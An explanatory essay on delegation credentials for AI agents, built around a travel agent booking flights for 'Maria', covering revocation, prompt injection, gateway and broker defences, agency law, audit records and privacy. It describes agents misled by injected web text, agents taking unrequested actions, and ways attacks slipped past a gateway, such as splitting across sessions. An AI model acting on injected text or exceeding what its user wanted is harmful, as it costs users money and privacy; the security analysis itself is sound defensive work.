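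Information the agent has already shared is harder to deal with. By 14:06, the travel agent may have given the airline Maria's passport number and sent her itinerary to a fare-search company. Without a valid credential, the two companies can't fetch more, but they still have their copies. Maria can ask them to delete the copies, but the status list can't force them to or show whether they did.

The times matter if Maria disputes a charge. Looker and colleagues let an issuer offer old status lists on request, but advise against it without a strong reason because old lists make tracking easier. If the airline charged Maria at 14:08, the list published at 14:05 could show that her credential still appeared valid. She would need the provider's log to show that she cancelled at 14:06.

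## Does a valid credential show that the person wanted the action?

Suppose Maria doesn't cancel. The agent buys the 372-euro seat, and the airline finds nothing wrong with the signatures, limits or expiry times. That evening she learns that the same flight had seats for 210 euros. The agent had read a page recommending the flexible fare to business travellers and treated the advice as part of its task. The purchase was within her limits, but she wouldn't have chosen that fare.

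If the airline replies that Maria authorized the purchase, it could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What would establish it | Does her credential establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | A check with the signer's public key | Yes |
| The action is within scope | A comparison of the request with the permission | Yes, if the service checks every limit |
| The agent followed her instruction | Her words, what the agent read, and somebody's judgment | No |
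| She would endorse the result | Her own answer about this purchase | No |

South and colleagues want outside parties to verify that the requester is an agent, whom it acts for and what it may do. These three facts concern only the first two claims.

The essay *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* gives a similar example, in which a hotel-booking tool feeds an agent text that favours one hotel chain. The agent recommends that chain without exceeding its authority. The essay notes that the delegation token is passed along but the user's preferences are not. It proposes sending a signed statement of those preferences, such as a wish for a quiet hotel, along with the permission. That would help the next agent and give Maria evidence in a dispute. But an airline's software can't determine whether a 7 a.m. departure respects "nothing too early". A person or another model would have to judge, and hostile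 text can mislead that model too.

The best evidence for the fourth claim is Maria's approval of the exact purchase, but the strength of that evidence depends on what she knew at the time. If the agent wrongly told her that 372 euros was the lowest fare, she might approve a seat she wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

Maria's wishes can also change after she signs. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* warns that authority that was valid when granted may no longer fit the situation when an agent uses it. If Maria's client moves the meeting to Hamburg at noon and she forgets about the agent, her credential is still as valid as it was at 8:30. A human assistant who heard about the change would probably call her before buying the ticket.

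### What can go wrong

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake words on a web page for instructions. Using this to control an agent is called prompt injection. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that prompt injection can change an agent's behaviour after an authorization check has succeeded. A signature on the agent's output can show who released it, but not that it was harmless. In a public competition with 272,000 attempted attacks, attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

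An agent can also misunderstand its task without any attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found one that measured how often coding agents take harmless-looking actions that nobody requested. The rate reached 17.1% under realistic prompts, and none of the access-control papers in the review dealt with the problem. The result shows that an agent can do things its user didn't ask for while staying within its permissions. But 17.1% is a maximum from programming tasks, so we can't use it to estimate how often an AI travel agent would, say, enrol Maria in a loyalty scheme.

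If a thief obtains the agent's private key, the thief's signatures are as valid as the agent's own. Maria's limits still apply, so a stolen permission for one flight is much less useful to the thief than her password would be.

The limits do nothing at a service that ignores them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. It didn't measure whether servers enforce spending limits, but a server that doesn't authenticate callers is unlikely to check what Maria permitted.

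Finally, two actions that are harmless separately can do damage together. Maria might let an agent read her travel documents and send messages to hotels. The agent could use both permissions to send her passport number to a stranger. A service that checks one request at a time would approve each step.

### Bounded Agents

Xabier Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) addresses this last problem by keeping a history of the session. Every tool call goes through a gateway outside the model. At the start of a session, the gateway receives a signed record that states the declared task, lists the permitted resources, action types and data classes, and forbids certain combinations of actions. The record also sets budgets for the number of handovers, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, activity across different domains and computing cost.

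Before each action, the gateway checks that:

1. The request comes from a verified member of the delegation chain.
2. The action fits the scope and the remaining budget, and doesn't complete a banned combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. The audit log is available to record the action.
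6. The action fits the declared task.

Suppose the policy bans reading a passport and sending an outside message in the same session. The agent reads Maria's passport, and the gateway logs the read. When the agent then tries to message a hotel, the gateway blocks the message, even though Maria permitted both actions. Policies can also ban longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to a file and then sharing the file.

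#### Two guarantees

The first guarantee concerns how much damage an agent could do after a handover. In simplified notation:

```
reach(agent) = resources in its scope whose damage score
               fits within its remaining budget

reach(child) ⊆ reach(parent)
```

An attacker who takes over the payment agent can reach no more than the travel agent could have. This follows from attenuation, as long as everything the parent has already spent counts against the child's budget.

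The second guarantee is that no series of approved actions can produce an outcome that the policy prohibits. Muruaga proves this by contradiction. If a series did produce such an outcome, it must have included a banned pair of actions. But the gateway would have refused the second action of the pair, because the first was already in the history.

The proof assumes that every prohibited outcome requires at least two actions, and that the policy bans a pair of actions necessary for each outcome. It also assumes that the gateway decides on requests one at a time and that the rules stay the same throughout the session. Most of the difficulty is therefore in writing a complete list of banned combinations.

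Another exception covers tasks that need both actions in a banned pair. If Maria asks the agent to send her passport details to the airline, the declared task can lift the ban on both reading the passport and sending a message. The agent could then send the details to the wrong address, unless another rule stops it. A declared task can't lift bans on longer sequences.

#### Tests

Muruaga tested the design on three public collections of attacks. For the AgentDojo tests in the table, the test program inserted the attacker's action directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. These results measure how well the gateway works when the model does nothing to stop an attack.

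| Attacks | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 544 data thefts | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, 510 cases of direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, 200 disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, 200 stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money to an attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
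| AgentDojo, manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 60.4% result is the clearest evidence of the design's limits. These attacks needed only one action of a permitted type, so there was no combination of actions to ban. The gateway mostly checks the type of action and the resource, and leaves other software to check details such as the recipient of a payment. Maria's limits on price and route would catch some of these cases.

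In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as adding a calendar entry when the user had also asked for one. The other four succeeded because the policy didn't ban reading something and then deleting it.

Small mistakes in the policy can let many attacks through. When Muruaga removed one banned pair, the success rate for data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. In Agent Security Bench, the same kind of omission let every disruptive attack through. All the stealthy attacks that survived in that benchmark used two tools labelled as writing data that actually sent it elsewhere. Each setting had only three to nine banned pairs, so a person could review the list, but they would have to notice what was missing.

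Muruaga also ran 99 delegation chains of two to eight handovers, all with the expected result, and designed 24 variants of attacks on the gateway itself. The gateway blocked 23 of them. The other variant succeeded by spreading the attack over two sessions, because the gateway starts each session with an empty history.

The protection also blocks legitimate work. In 949 AgentDojo trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals. Travel tasks were affected least, with completion going from 59.8% to 55.7% without approvals and 60.0% with them. Completion of banking tasks fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and 58.8% with them. A real person would take longer to answer than the simulated one and might approve the wrong request.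 The checks themselves took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

All of these tests are simulations, and the attacks on the gateway are Muruaga's own. The results support checking an agent's history, especially to prevent data theft, but the zeros apply only to attacks that the policy's author anticipated.

### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi propose a stricter test for any system of agents. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent must be unable to exceed its delegated authority or use a stolen credential from another machine, and it must leave a record that others can trace.

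They found that three popular tools for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, provide no such protection by default, though developers can add it themselves. They ran a test in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They also read the MCP authorization rules, which offer partial protection because each token works at only one server. But MCP doesn't narrow permissions when one agent hands work to another.

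Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It gives each agent a narrow, short-lived token tied to that agent's identity and checks the token at every call. In 2,000 simulated cases, an agent controlled by an attacker could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 actions in the simulation when it had a shared, unrestricted token. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, and each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

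The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that the agents received. The more important result is that this number doesn't grow when a company adds tools. With the broker, giving the company's agents access to another thousand tools wouldn't put Maria's booking at greater risk.

One attack succeeded because the broker accepted a stolen token if the thief could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. Tying tokens to identities therefore helps only if the identities are hard to steal.

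The paper also reports that the broker blocked the "confused deputy" attack, in which someone tricks an authorized agent into misusing its authority. That claim is too broad if it includes misuse within the agent's limits. The broker checks the signature, revocation, identity and limits, and a poor choice of seat for 390 euros would pass all four checks. Both authors work for a company that sells a related product, they haven't released the broker, and their tests didn't include a live model. The paper covers stolen tokens and handovers more fully than *Bounded Agents* does, but unlike *Bounded Agents*, it has no rule against harmful combinations.

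### Does one unverifiable agent spoil the chain?

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, asks whether others can check that an agent ran the model it claims to run. A signature can't show this, because an agent with a valid key can run a different model and sign the output.

One way to check whether an agent's declared model produced an action is to run the model again on the recorded input and compare the results. Suppose Maria's travel agent orders a 372-euro seat, a payment agent prepares the payment and a card agent makes it. The travel agent's model gives different answers each time, so a repeat run can't show that it produced the order. A repeat run can still show that the payment agent processed the order correctly.

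Zhou concludes that one unverifiable agent breaks this kind of verification for every agent after it, even if each later agent passes its own check. Zhou assumes that the person at the start is honest, that each sender signs its message so a dishonest agent can't invent its own input, and that nothing later in the chain makes a fresh check. A fresh check can restore verification from that point, whether it is a person approving the order, secure hardware attesting which program ran, or a second, independent run.

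The result is correct for that definition of verification, but some later checks are still useful. Whatever the travel agent did, the airline can verify the card agent's signature and enforce Maria's limit by refusing a 900-euro purchase, even though it has lost evidence about where the order came from.

A fully verifiable chain wouldn't prove that Maria got what she wanted either. If a misleading page caused the travel agent's declared model to make a mistake, a repeat run with the same page would probably produce the same mistake, so the original run would pass the check.

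Reproducing a model's output is also difficult in practice. Zhou ran nine models several times on the same prompts, using settings meant to minimize variation. The average share of matching characters ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5, both now old models. The measure compares characters position by position, so one extra word near the beginning can make two otherwise identical answers look very different.

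Passing a sample of such tests gives a statistical guarantee. With n independent tests and 99% confidence, the share of similar requests on which a substituted model would give a noticeably different answer is at most

```
1 − 0.01^(1/n)
```

For 200 tests, this is about 2.3%. That might be reassuring for a fare search, but a thief needs only one bad payment to steal from Maria.

Zhou recommends placing the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the others at the end, where no later agent depends on them. This advice needs care when the chain makes purchases, because the last agent is often the one that spends the money.

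### Limits outside the model

Defenders of delegation credentials can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a credential doesn't have to prove what Maria wanted, because restrictions enforced outside the model limit the damage even when deceptive input misdirects the model.

This is also why Kasselman and colleagues' AIMS draft forbids the language model any access to credentials. Hostile text could cause a model that can read a key to misuse or reveal it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a separate custodian holds the credentials. The model requests an operation, and the custodian checks the permission and carries out the operation. In MiniScope, one of these systems, the agent never receives a credential it could reuse.

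Keeping the key out of the prompt achieves little if the model can run code on the same computer as the custodian and read the custodian's files. The custodian also has to check each request against Maria's limits before signing it.

Under those conditions, the reply is convincing for Maria's flight. The worst that a completely misled agent can do with her permission is buy a useless ticket for 400 euros. She can decide in advance that the convenience is worth that risk, without knowing how the model works or how often attackers fool it.

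The reply is weaker for broad tasks. If Maria asks an agent to manage her email, it needs to read private messages and write to many people. An attacker could do serious harm without exceeding those permissions, and narrowing them much further would stop the agent from doing its job. Banning a combination helps only if the task doesn't require it. For such tasks, she has to rely on the model's behaviour or approve important messages herself.

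Spending limits also don't limit harm to privacy. An agent with a 400-euro limit for a booking can still leak the traveler's passport number. It would be safer for the custodian to hold the number until the agent has found a seat and then send it straight to the airline, so that the model never receives it.

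## How does the link to a named person affect liability and privacy?

Suppose the limits fail, and the agent buys a 600-euro business-class seat although Maria allowed at most 400 euros. Maria wants a refund, but the airline objects. The airline can identify her from the credential, so it knows whom to bill. Whether she has to pay is a legal question that depends largely on what the airline saw before it sold the seat.

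### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency determines when one person (the principal) is legally responsible for what another person (the agent) does on their behalf. In US law, actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. If Maria tells a human assistant to spend up to 400 euros, the assistant has actual authority to buy the 372-euro seat but not the 600-euro one.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that an outsider reasonably believes she authorized, even if she never did. South and colleagues base their account of the doctrine on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, but they omit the condition that the outsider's belief must come from something the principal said or did. If Maria has told the airline that her assistant books her travel, the airline can usually make her pay for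 an ordinary booking, even if it exceeds a limit the airline didn't know about, but it can't make her pay for a booking by a stranger who merely claims to work for her.

This rule spares sellers from investigating every buyer's representative. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation reduces the need for the rule, because a service can check the agent's authority instead of judging it by appearances.

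That is convincing for the 372-euro seat. When the agent overspends, the result depends on how it happened. These are predictions from the general doctrine, not decided cases:

| What happened | Could the airline reasonably believe that Maria had agreed? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The airline received the 400-euro limit, but its software ignored it | No | Maria can refuse to pay |
| The airline never asked for a credential, and the agent used the login Maria gave it | Perhaps, because she gave the agent her login | Uncertain, and a limit the airline never saw may not help her |
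| The model wrote 4,000 euros instead of 400, and Maria approved the policy without noticing | Yes | Maria has to pay |
| The agent bought a 300-euro seat from each of two airlines, and both saw the 400-euro limit | Yes, at both airlines | Maria has to pay both |
| A dishonest employee at her login provider created the permission | Yes, but nothing Maria did led to that belief | Maria can refuse, and the airline may have a claim against the provider |

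The mistaken 4,000-euro limit complicates South and colleagues' claim because the airline is still relying on appearances, which the credential now supplies. The credential makes those appearances far more precise, which is valuable, but Maria may find it harder to dispute a signed number than an airline's vague impression of her assistant.

Cancelling a credential causes a similar problem. Under the *Restatement*, an agent whose actual authority has been withdrawn keeps apparent authority for as long as the other side can reasonably believe it is still authorized. If Maria cancels the credential at 14:06 and the airline sells the seat at 14:08 after checking a status list from 14:05, the airline has a decent argument that the sale binds her. A court would have to decide how old a list a careful airline can rely on.

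The credential helps Maria most when it shows the right limit and the airline ignores it. This gives airlines an incentive not to ask for credentials, since nobody can easily blame them for ignoring a limit they never saw. The incentive would weaken if credentials became so common that courts considered it careless not to ask. Maria also has to act promptly. If she learns about the 600-euro ticket and flies on it anyway, a court will probably treat that as approval.

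Agency law also assumes that the agent is a person. A human assistant who overspent might owe Maria the difference, but a program has no money and can't be held liable. The loss therefore falls on Maria, the airline or the company behind the agent. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and South and colleagues consider it uncertain how the doctrine will adapt to autonomous software.

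### Contracts made by programs

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 US states have adopted, deals with programs more directly. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms. European law would probably govern Maria's flight from Lisbon, but under UETA she couldn't get out of the purchase just because no human approved it.

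Under UETA, if the two sides have also agreed on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to undo an error that the procedure would have caught. South and colleagues compare authenticated delegation to such a procedure, but the comparison works only if Maria and the airline have agreed to use it. If the airline's terms promise to check every purchase against the customer's credential and its software doesn't, she has a good case for cancelling the 600-euro ticket. The rule doesn't help her if her agent simply attaches a credential that the airline never agreed to read.

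Another rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave them no reasonable way to correct it. If Maria had typed 4,000 instead of 400 into the travel company's app, and the app had shown her no review screen, she might be able to use this rule against the company. The rule is much less useful if she typed 400 and the program made the mistake.

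South and colleagues also discuss a dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

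The decision is good evidence that a company can't disown its software's statements to customers. The decision would help Maria if the airline's chatbot had told her agent that the 600-euro ticket was refundable. But the customer in that case had no agent, and nobody exceeded a spending limit, so it is weak evidence on whether Maria must pay for her own agent's purchase.

### Who is acting when an agent uses a website?

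A US appeals court considered a related question in August 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorized computer access, and a similar California law.

Amazon won the first ruling in March. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court reasoned that if a website prohibits AI agents from entering user accounts, an agent that continues to do so may break the law even with the user's permission. On that view, Maria's credential could prove exactly what she authorized and still not entitle her agent to use the airline's website.

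The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when she gives the agent a task there. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes." The court relied partly on the fact that Perplexity's software sends screen information through the user's device, so an agent that runs entirely on a travel company's servers might get a different result.

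The ruling concerns computer access, and the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. The case now returns to the lower court (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The ruling could also hurt users in other cases. If courts applied the same idea to contracts, the 600-euro purchase might count as Maria's own act, much as if she had clicked the wrong button. She could then find it harder to argue that an agent had exceeded its authority, because legally there would be no separate agent.

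### Evidence for a dispute

The credential shows what someone permitted. To assign blame for the 600-euro seat, a court or card company would also want to know what Maria asked for, what she saw when she approved it, what messages the agents exchanged, and what the airline received and checked. If a web page misled the travel agent, they would also need a copy of the page as the agent read it.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from almost the same problem. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without connected records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

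Their September draft proposes four types of record. If the travel agent gave the payment agent too much authority, Maria's records might show:

| Time | Type of record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:29 | Interaction | Maria asks for one flight at no more than 400 euros |
| 08:30 | Authorization transition | Maria approves that permission for 24 hours |
| 14:04 | Delegation | The travel agent lets the payment agent spend up to 600 euros |
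| 14:05 | Action | The payment agent buys a 600-euro seat from the airline |

All four entries share a trace identifier, and each refers to an earlier event. They show that the travel agent passed on more authority than it had. The airline's conduct is also in question, because it should have noticed that the payment agent's grant was wider than Maria's.

Each participant records its own part, so the airline's record shows the request it received, not the agent's account of it. A separate auditing service puts the records into a common format and signs them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want this service to be independent, because an agent's own log can't settle a dispute about that agent. They also allow a cheaper arrangement in which every agent keeps its own store and sends copies to the agents it deals with, but then everyone has to trust the companies that run the agents.

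Two optional mechanisms make the records harder to dispute. Attestation gives evidence of which software produced a record and how that software was configured at the time. A transparency log is a public or shared list to which entries can only be added. It issues a receipt for each record, so the travel company can't later deny that the 14:04 entry existed or quietly replace it with one that says 400. Neither mechanism proves that an entry was true when written.

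Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. It also doesn't make the model behave well. It works only after the event, so it might help Maria recover 600 euros but wouldn't stop the agent from spending them.

#### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

The draft supports AUDIT, a proposed IETF working group. New groups often start with a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where people discuss whether a problem is clear enough and has enough support. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested one in May with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. They expected about 100 people.

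The request proposed a common format for audit records and a way to pass the trace information between companies. It also listed six groups whose technology overlaps with the proposal, including OAuth and WIMSE. The IETF's history of the request shows that its status changed from "proposed" to "declined" on 6 July, but gives no reason.

The session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco instead. The IETF agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside the most time, 30 minutes, for an open discussion of the group's scope and charter. Speakers presented use cases for ordinary users, companies that set up cloud services, and audits of audio and text. The architecture talk covered privacy and the difference between logging and auditing.

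By early December the IETF had not announced a working group. The architecture is still an individual draft with placeholder field names, and the draft expires on 11 March 2027 unless someone updates it. For now, Maria will have to rely on whatever records the travel company and the airline keep as evidence.

### What the link reveals

The records that help Maria get a refund can also reveal a lot about her, most obviously to her login provider. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID Provider that handles every authentication can track a person's agents across services and build a profile. The provider could also require services to share their logs.

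The provider can do this without reading any messages. If it sees Maria's agent present credentials to a cancer clinic, a debt adviser and a recruitment site in the same month, the names alone are revealing. If her employer runs the provider, the recruitment site alone could cause trouble for her. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for a person's work assistant and private assistant. This would hide the job search from her employer, as long as Maria remembers to use the right one.

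Services can learn different things from an agent than from a person browsing, especially if the agent's credential states its purpose. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find an affordable flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. An ordinary browsing history might suggest some of these details, but the instruction includes them explicitly. South and colleagues' delegation token can include a summary of the agent's goal, so an airline could receive much of that instruction along with the permission.

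Even the spending limit is sensitive. An airline that knows Maria will pay up to 400 euros has a reason to offer her a seat for 399. AP2 reduces this problem by putting the amount in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money, not the seller.

Audit records add to the exposure because their purpose is to connect events. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the information companies share to link their records reveals a lot about a task. The trace identifier shows that the task exists and roughly how large it is. The delegation chain shows who took part earlier, by name or pseudonym, and the references to earlier events show how the steps fit together. Companies already use similar data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts. Even a transparency log that contains only a hash of a record reveals that something happened at a particular time.

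The simplest remedy is to leave information out of the credential. To sell Maria a ticket, the airline needs a route and a passenger's name, but not her reason for travelling. The travel company can keep the reason in its own records and produce it if there is a dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest something similar for conversations, with only a hash in the public log and the text stored elsewhere. However, the text may be gone when somebody needs it, and it can't be recovered from the hash.

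### Hiding the person from the service

#### A different pseudonym for each service

OpenID Connect already allows a provider to identify the same user differently at each service. One way to create these pairwise pseudonyms is with a hash:

```
pseudonym = H(service's name, Maria's account number, provider's secret)
```

The airline always sees the same pseudonym for Maria, so it can recognize her when she returns. A hotel sees a different one, and neither company can calculate the pseudonym the other sees without the provider's secret.

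This stops two services from matching her by comparing account identifiers, but her provider can still track her across all the services. The services can also match her by her email address, card number or passport. If her agent signs its requests to the airline and the hotel with the same private key, they can match her by the public key too.

Pairwise pseudonyms also work poorly when one permission covers several airlines. The three-token design gives Maria one user ID token with one "sub" value, and her delegation token contains a hash of that ID token. To give each airline a different pseudonym, the provider would have to issue a separate ID token for each airline, and Maria would need a separate delegation token for each ID token. Whoever kept the shared record for her one-booking limit would also need to recognize her at every airline, which the pseudonyms are meant to prevent.

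#### Showing only some of the claims

Selective disclosure lets the agent present only part of a credential. In a common method, the issuer combines each claim with a random value, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The agent then reveals only the claims it chooses, with their random values. The recipient, such as an airline, hashes these and checks that the results are on the signed list. Without the random values, the airline could guess a hidden claim, such as "needs a wheelchair: yes", and test the guess by hashing it.

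A fare-search company could see, without learning Maria's name, that the agent has permission to search. The airline will still need her name for the ticket, so the privacy benefit comes mostly before the purchase.

Hiding claims doesn't make the credential anonymous, because its signature and hashes are the same each time and two services can compare them to tell that they saw the same credential. Single-use credentials prevent this, as they do with status lists, but they require more signing and storage. The agent also has to choose what to reveal, and instructions on a hostile page might cause it to reveal everything. It is safer to have a separate program make that choice by applying Maria's rules.

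#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Maria's agent could prove that it holds an unexpired permission from a trusted issuer, and that the permission covers a 372-euro seat. The airline would check the proof with the issuer's public key, without seeing the credential, Maria's identifier or the 400-euro limit. Some signature schemes let the agent create a new proof each time, so two airlines can't tell that the proofs came from the same credential.

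In theory, this offers the best protection of the three, but it makes other checks harder. Revealing the credential's position in a status list would identify it, so the agent must prove that the credential hasn't been revoked without giving that position. Counting purchases requires a similar technique. Phones and security keys also tend to produce ordinary signatures, which are awkward to use in such proofs, so developers would need new software at both ends. The proof also doesn't hide anything Maria enters on the booking form.

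#### Authority without identity

Flanagan notes that a service can sometimes establish that an agent has authority without knowing who gave it. A cloakroom attendant, for example, returns a coat to whoever has the ticket without asking for a name. Deville's credential for cancelling one rental car could work the same way, with a cryptographic key in place of the ticket.

Accepting an anonymous agent works well when the possible damage is small or somebody has paid in advance. A fare-search company might sell 100 searches to an anonymous agent and stop answering after the hundredth. A car rental company would be foolish to hand over a car on the same basis, because it needs someone to pursue if the car doesn't come back.

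### Unmasking under set conditions

Each of these methods makes later investigation harder. If the fare-search company knows Maria's agent only by a pseudonym and the agent floods its servers with requests, the company can block the pseudonym but can't bill anyone. If every company knows the agent by a different pseudonym, an auditor can't easily link the 08:30 approval to the 14:05 purchase. Full identification solves both problems, but it also lets the companies watch everyone whose agent never did anything wrong.

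One compromise is to hide Maria's identity from the service but let a named party reveal it under conditions set in advance. The procedure could work like this:

1. Maria's provider encrypts her identity with the public key of an independent party, such as an arbitrator, and signs the result.
2. Her agent presents this encrypted identity to the fare-search company, along with proof of its permission. The company checks the provider's signature, so it knows that the provider vouches for the contents, but it can't read them.
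3. If the company suffers damage above an agreed amount, it sends the encrypted identity and its evidence to the arbitrator.
4. The arbitrator decides whether the evidence meets the conditions. If it does, the arbitrator decrypts the identity and tells the company whom to pursue.

The provider has to encrypt her identity afresh for each service, because otherwise the encrypted text itself becomes an identifier that companies can compare.

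Kühlewind and Birkholz propose two ways to limit who can read the identifiers in a delegation chain. Participants can encrypt them so that only a particular auditor can read them. Or the travel company can replace the whole chain with a meaningless identifier when a request leaves its systems, and keep the key that links the two in its own audit store. Their draft doesn't specify when anyone may find out who an identifier refers to, which is the condition Maria would care about.

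Keeping the key at the travel company is simple, but it is a poor choice for the 600-euro dispute because the company's agent may have caused the problem and the company would control the evidence of who did what. It could delay releasing the record, lose it, or release only the parts that suit it. An independent auditor would have less reason to do any of these.

Encryption can't enforce the conditions, though. An arbitrator who can decrypt Maria's identity after a proven loss can also decrypt it for a curious employee, a hacker or a government without proof of loss. Splitting the decryption key among three organizations, so that decryption requires any two of them, makes secret unmasking harder. It also slows legitimate requests, and few people will go through that for a 600-euro ticket. A published log of every unmasking would at least let Maria find out that someone had decrypted her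 identity.

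## Do delegation credentials make a central registry of agents unnecessary?

Maria can be identified only if her login provider recorded who she is and is still in business when somebody asks. Some legal scholars and lawmakers want a more dependable record, so they propose a central registry, a single authoritative list where agents, or the people and companies responsible for them, would have to register. Supporters of credentials reply that the airline can already check what it needs from the credential the agent carries.

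The supporters of credentials are mostly right about Maria's flight, because the airline can sell her a seat without consulting a list of all agents. The case for a registry is stronger when someone wants to stop every agent that shares a fault, or when an agent harms a person who never agreed to deal with it.

### Lists that people call registries

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "registry", which people use for at least five different lists:

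| List | Who keeps it | What it might record in Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Public list required by law | A government, or a body it appoints | The travel company, its agent and an address for legal papers |
| Company inventory | The company that runs or uses the agents | The travel agent program, the team in charge of it and what it may do |
| Discovery directory | A company or an industry group | Where to find a payment agent and what it offers |
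| Trusted-issuer list | The airline, or somebody it relies on | The login providers whose signatures the airline accepts |
| Client records | An authorization server | The travel program's identifier, web addresses and public keys |

Only the public list is a central registry in the sense that matters here. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems in listed fields, such as hiring and credit, to register them on a list of this kind. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU register records that a system exists and who provides it. A program that books flights would probably fall outside this requirement, and even if it were listed, its entry wouldn't show what Maria had permitted.

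A discovery directory helps agents find services, as a phone book does for people, but a listing is not a reason to trust a service. MCP's maintainers launched such a directory in 2025 for the servers that agents can connect to.

Even the best-known credential design, the three-token proposal, has Maria register her agent with an OpenID Provider. South and colleagues suggest adapting OAuth's procedure for registering clients so that a service can ask the provider for more information about the agent. These client records wouldn't form a central registry, because Maria can choose her provider. But most people might choose the same two or three companies, which would then hold records of most agents.

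### The case against a central registry

An agent carries its signed credential with it, so once the airline has the provider's public key, the airline's own computers can check the signature in a fraction of a millisecond, even if the provider is offline. Checking a registry requires a query over the internet. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who argue for a registry in *How to Count AIs*, expect each check to take roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. That is fast enough for buying a plane ticket, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want identification to work for agents that exist for anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years, and the shortest-lived of these would stop running before the check finished.

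A registry that every service must consult is also a single point of failure. If it went offline for an hour, airlines would have to turn away every agent or let them all in unchecked. It could also be used for surveillance, since each query reveals which agent is dealing with which business. South and colleagues make this criticism of a single large login provider, and a national registry could collect far more of this information.

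Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that attackers could steal a company's private database linking agents to users, or that an overreaching government could force the company to reveal who was behind particular systems. A central registry would combine many such databases into one target.

Whoever runs the registry can also keep people out of it. Maria might prefer a small open-source agent on her laptop to one from a large company. If the registry accepts only companies with audited software, she can't use her agent with any service that requires registration.

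The simplest objection is that registering an agent doesn't give it permission to act for someone. A registry entry can confirm that the travel agent program is real and that the travel company runs it, but the airline still needs Maria's credential to know that she agreed to pay up to 400 euros. If that credential comes from a provider that knows Maria and that the airline trusts, the registry adds little to the sale.

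### The case for registration

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for records of AI agents similar to company registrations, because someone who made a contract with an agent may have no idea which user sent it. To sue a company, you need to know where to deliver the legal papers. Registration gives you an official contact and address in each state where the company does business, so you don't have to track down the shareholders.

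Services would help enforce registration. Employers already face penalties for hiring someone without checking that the person is allowed to work in the country. If businesses had a similar duty to check an agent's registration, a regulator could quickly make an agent almost worthless by cancelling its registration. Hadfield describes this as a form of off-switch.

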